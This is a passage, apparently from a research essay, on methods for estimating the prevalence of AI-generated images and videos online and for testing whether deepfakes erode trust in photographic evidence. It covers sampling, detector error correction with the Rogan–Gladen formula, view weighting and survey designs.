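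Of the 344 synthetic TikTok posts that Stanusch and colleagues found, 101 also contained imagery not made by AI, so researchers should count individual pictures and video shots instead of whole posts. Stanusch and colleagues also let their coders answer "unsure", which is better than forcing them to guess.

A minimum picture size would help exclude the buttons and icons that fill web pages, just as the 500-character minimum excludes short text. But excluding too much would bias the count. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying AI-image detection, leaves out collages and pictures dominated by text. This makes sense for testing detectors, but people often write false claims across pictures, and a count of misleading pictures has to include these pictures.

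### Where to find the pictures

Researchers could collect pictures from the open web. Studies of text in Common Crawl used the words on each page, but researchers studying pictures would have to download them from the addresses in the page's code, and many pictures from older scans will have disappeared. The Wayback Machine may be a better source because it also saves image files. Its index records each file's type and the date of its first capture, both of which Dolezal and colleagues already used to sample web pages. If the archive captured a picture in 2019, no current generator can have made it.

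A sample of the open web misses anything behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks crawlers. That excludes much of social media, where many people see pictures of current events.

Another option is to sample platforms directly. The fact-checking organization Science Feedback and its partners have come closest to doing this. For *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), they collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in October 2025, on five topics such as migration and the war in Ukraine. They drew a sample of 500 posts per platform in each of four European countries, weighted by views, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. This sample reflects what people see much better than a random sample of web pages would, but it covers only those topics and countries.

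Researchers also depend on the platforms' cooperation. EU law lets researchers request public data from large platforms, but according to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025), only LinkedIn supplied the random sample the team asked for, and TikTok granted access too late for that round.

Volunteers could instead record what appears on their phones. This would capture personalized feeds, which no outside search can reproduce. However, the volunteers might not be typical users, and their friends' private pictures would need protection. The study should keep results from the open web, platforms and volunteers separate, because a figure for one may be badly wrong for another.

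Production totals can't replace any of these samples. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from six companies to get about 6.2 billion AI-generated videos a year, 3.8 billion of them from Grok Imagine. But someone may generate ten versions of a clip and post one, or none, so dividing 6.2 billion by the number of videos online would not give the share that is synthetic.

### Handling copies and views

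The same picture may appear on thousands of pages. Researchers can find exact copies by comparing hashes. To find cropped or compressed copies, they can use software that turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content, then group pictures with similar lists.

But grouping near copies could hide some of the most important deepfakes. Such software would rate a genuine photograph of a soldier and a version with a different badge as almost identical. If researchers kept only one picture from each group, they might throw away the fake. They should use the groups to save labellers time, but still check the differences between versions. They should also record how many copies each picture has, since a widely copied picture reaches more people.

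Exposure differs from prevalence in that it weights each picture by its number of views. Suppose a sample contains 950 authentic pictures with 1,000 views each, 49 synthetic pictures with 100 views each, and one synthetic picture with a million views. Synthetic pictures make up 5% of the sample but receive 51% of the views. Without the one popular picture, the remaining synthetic pictures would receive about 0.5%.

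An ordinary random sample could easily miss that picture, so researchers should either include all the most-viewed pictures, as Visokay and colleagues included every site in their top group, or make each picture's chance of selection proportional to its views.

Websites rarely publish view counts, so Visokay and colleagues propose using PageRank instead, which can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. The sites in their top PageRank group had 4.2% of pages but would receive 30.2% of this reader's time. AI text was least common on those sites, at 11.6% of pages in August 2026, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. The reader would therefore see AI text less often than the overall figure of 23.6% suggests. PageRank is a rough substitute for picture views because it doesn't measure whether anyone scrolled far enough to see the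 pictures.

### Checking the detector on known pictures

Researchers should measure a detector's error rates on pictures like those in the study. For authentic examples, they could use pictures that the Wayback Machine saved before 2021, after removing the few computer-generated faces from that time. They would also need new photographs, because older ones lack the processing that current phones apply. They could pay several thousand people to photograph ordinary scenes with their own phones and post the pictures online.

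This set of authentic pictures would have to be large. If the true false positive rate is about 15%, a test on 1,200 pictures measures it to within about two percentage points, and measuring it to within half a point takes nearly 20,000.

Researchers could make synthetic examples with current generators, but their prompts may produce different pictures from those people post. Fact-checks are a source of fakes that circulated. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a pipeline that searched 3,841 fact-checking articles and extracted 2,884 images from 2025 that it classified as AI-generated. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found that about 92% were classified correctly. Fact-checked fakes are probably easier to detect than average, since somebody has already caught them, so a test should include both these and newly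 generated images.

People should also label a random subsample of the study's own pictures. They would need to search for earlier copies, read any provenance data and contact whoever posted each picture, because people judging realistic portraits by eye do little better than chance. Participants in Pavão's experiment improved little with repeated attempts. Two people should label each picture independently so that researchers can measure how often they disagree. This takes time, so researchers would still need a detector for most of the counting.

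### Correcting the count

The share of pictures that a detector flags includes some authentic pictures and leaves out some synthetic ones. Suppose a share p of all the pictures is synthetic. The detector flags a fraction of these equal to its true positive rate (TPR), and a fraction of the remaining 1 − p equal to its false positive rate (FPR). The total share flagged, q, is therefore:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

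Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, GPT-5-mini correctly flagged 55% of synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged 15.06% of real ones. If these rates applied to a large set of pictures of which 5% were synthetic, GPT-5-mini would flag 17.1% of the set (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.1506), and only about 16% of the flagged pictures would be synthetic. The correction recovers the true share of 5%, but only if the researchers know both rates accurately.

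| Error rates the researchers assume | Estimated share, when the true share is 5% |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 5.0% |
| FPR two points too low | 9.5% |
| FPR two points too high | 0% |
| TPR 15 points too high | 3.6% |

A two-point error in the false positive rate (FPR), the share of authentic pictures flagged as synthetic, would distort the estimate more here than a 15-point error in the share of synthetic pictures caught, because there are 19 times as many authentic pictures. Sampling more than 100,000 pictures would help little, since chance would move the estimate by only about 0.6 points in either direction at that size. But a test on 1,200 authentic pictures could easily leave the FPR wrong by two points, and the researchers could then report anything from no synthetic pictures to almost twice the true share.

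The rates in this example come from contested posts on X, not from the web at large, so GPT-5-mini might do better or worse on holiday snaps and product photographs. Open Pangram's false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.5% when researchers moved from a test collection to real English web pages. A similar change for pictures would make the estimate useless unless the researchers running the image study measured it.

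The hand-labelled subsample can replace borrowed error rates. In the example, the software flags about 171 of every 1,000 pictures, including 27 or 28 synthetic ones. The 829 it does not flag include another 22 or 23. If people correctly label random samples from both groups, they should find that about 16% of the flagged pictures and 2.7% of the others are synthetic. Weighting these percentages by the size of each group gives 5% again. Labelling only the flagged pictures would miss almost half of the synthetic ones.

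### Why pictures are harder to count than text

Dolezal and colleagues write that researchers had believed AI images and video were easier to detect than AI text. The evidence now suggests the opposite, at least for material people find online. Pangram 4, a commercial text detector, flagged only 2 of the 20,100 pre-2022 pages that Visokay and colleagues gave it. With so few false positives, correcting for them would matter much less. All six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested on images wrongly flagged at least 15% of the authentic ones.

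Generators also change quickly, which can hide a trend. The detector RINE caught about 75% of synthetic images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. If its false positive rate stayed at its overall average of 30.5%, the synthetic share could have risen from 5% to 25% without any change in the share of pictures RINE flagged. Researchers would have to measure the true positive rate again for every period, using the generators in use at the time. Generators can also disappear. OpenAI closed Sora's website and app in 2026, shortly after *Measured from the feed* had finished collecting data from Sora's public feed.

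Copying a web page usually leaves its words unchanged, but pictures lose detail when platforms compress them, so *REALIS* degrades its test images in several steps. For a full count, researchers would need to upload pictures already known to be real or synthetic to each platform, download them again and measure the detector's error rates for each platform.

New camera software causes a problem similar to the one that made the text estimate uncertain. If a new phone sharpens faces in a way that resembles a generator's output, a detector will flag more photographs even if nobody posts more fakes. Researchers couldn't discover this by testing the detector on photographs from 2019, so they would have to collect new authentic pictures for as long as the study ran.

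The longer a video is, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag part of it as synthetic. Suppose a detector checks one frame every ten seconds and wrongly flags 1% of authentic frames. If its mistakes are independent, a five-minute authentic video has about a 26% chance of containing at least one flagged frame, while a ten-second clip has a 1% chance. Platforms with longer videos would then seem to have more synthetic ones. Measuring error rates for each length of video would help. So would counting seconds of synthetic footage rather than whole videos, since a genuine news report may contain one short fake clip.

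Researchers can't rely on counting the labels that platforms apply, either. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognized some images from Meta's generator as AI-made, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC maintains one of the metadata standards that generators use to mark their images. A count of labels would partly measure which companies read each other's marks.

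### Whether anyone has done such a study

No study of this kind seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Each existing count covers a narrower set of pictures or lacks a correction for labelling errors.

Science Feedback's project is the closest to such a study, but it mainly measures misinformation. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that about 25% of TikTok posts were misleading when weighted by views, up from about 20% in the first round. On YouTube the share rose from about 8.5% to 12%. The second round also added a measure of AI-generated misinformation. This measure is more useful for studying deception than a count of all synthetic pictures, but it doesn't show how common synthetic pictures are among posts that aren't misleading.

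The project shows that repeated measurement with human fact-checkers is practical. With 2,000 posts per platform, the sampling error on a figure of 25% is usually no more than about two points, so the rise on TikTok is probably real for the topics the project covers.

### What a test of truth decay would need

Even a perfect count of synthetic pictures would not show whether photographs are losing their value as evidence, because many synthetic pictures are harmless and a few deepfakes can cause a lot of doubt.

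A better measure of deception would be the number of false claims about events per 1,000 picture views. Researchers would sample pictures in proportion to their views. Fact-checkers would write down what happened according to each picture and its caption together, mark that claim as true, false or impossible to settle, and record how the picture was made. The invented figures below show why researchers should count miscaptioned pictures too.

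| False event claims per 1,000 views | At the start | Later, if deepfakes replace old photographs | Later, if deepfakes add to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| With miscaptioned pictures | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| With synthetic pictures | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 30 |

Claims with synthetic pictures become five times as common in both cases, but people see more falsehoods overall only in the last column. A study would need about 6,200 pictures from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22 to 30. That is far more than the 250 article checks Dolezal and colleagues could have made for text, but Science Feedback's design already includes 12,000 posts in one round.

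Researchers should report separately the share of claims that fact-checkers cannot settle. If that share rises while the checkers' methods and effort stay the same, people are becoming less able to settle factual questions by evidence, which is part of what truth decay means here. Researchers should also check posts without pictures from the same feeds to learn whether pictures do more damage than text.

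To measure belief, researchers could survey a new random sample of people every six months. Some would see true and false pictures from the latest collection, with their captions and account names, and others would read the same claims without the pictures. Everyone would say how likely each event was to have happened. Researchers would report belief in true and false claims separately.

The group that only reads the claims would help separate a loss of trust in pictures from a general loss of trust in news. Suppose 60% of this group believe a set of true claims, compared with 80% of people who also see the pictures. If the figures five years later are 50% and 70%, people have become more sceptical in general, but pictures still add 20 points. If they are 60% and 65%, pictures add only 5 points and have lost most of their power to convince people of true claims. Every survey should include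 some of the same little-known recordings, so that a change in the material is not mistaken for a change in the audience.

These surveys would show whether belief changed, but not whether deepfakes caused the change. To test that, researchers could ask volunteers to install software that hides known deepfakes from half of them for several months, then compare how much the two groups believe genuine recordings. But both groups would still hear about deepfakes in the news, so the experiment would miss much of the harm that comes from knowing that deepfakes exist.

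The surveys would also start too late to show what people believed before realistic generators became common. Researchers could partly make up for this by repeating the 2021 experiment in which false denials worked against text but not against video, using the same recordings and politicians' statements. If denials of video now worked about as well as denials of text, that would be good evidence that video has lost an advantage it had in 2021.
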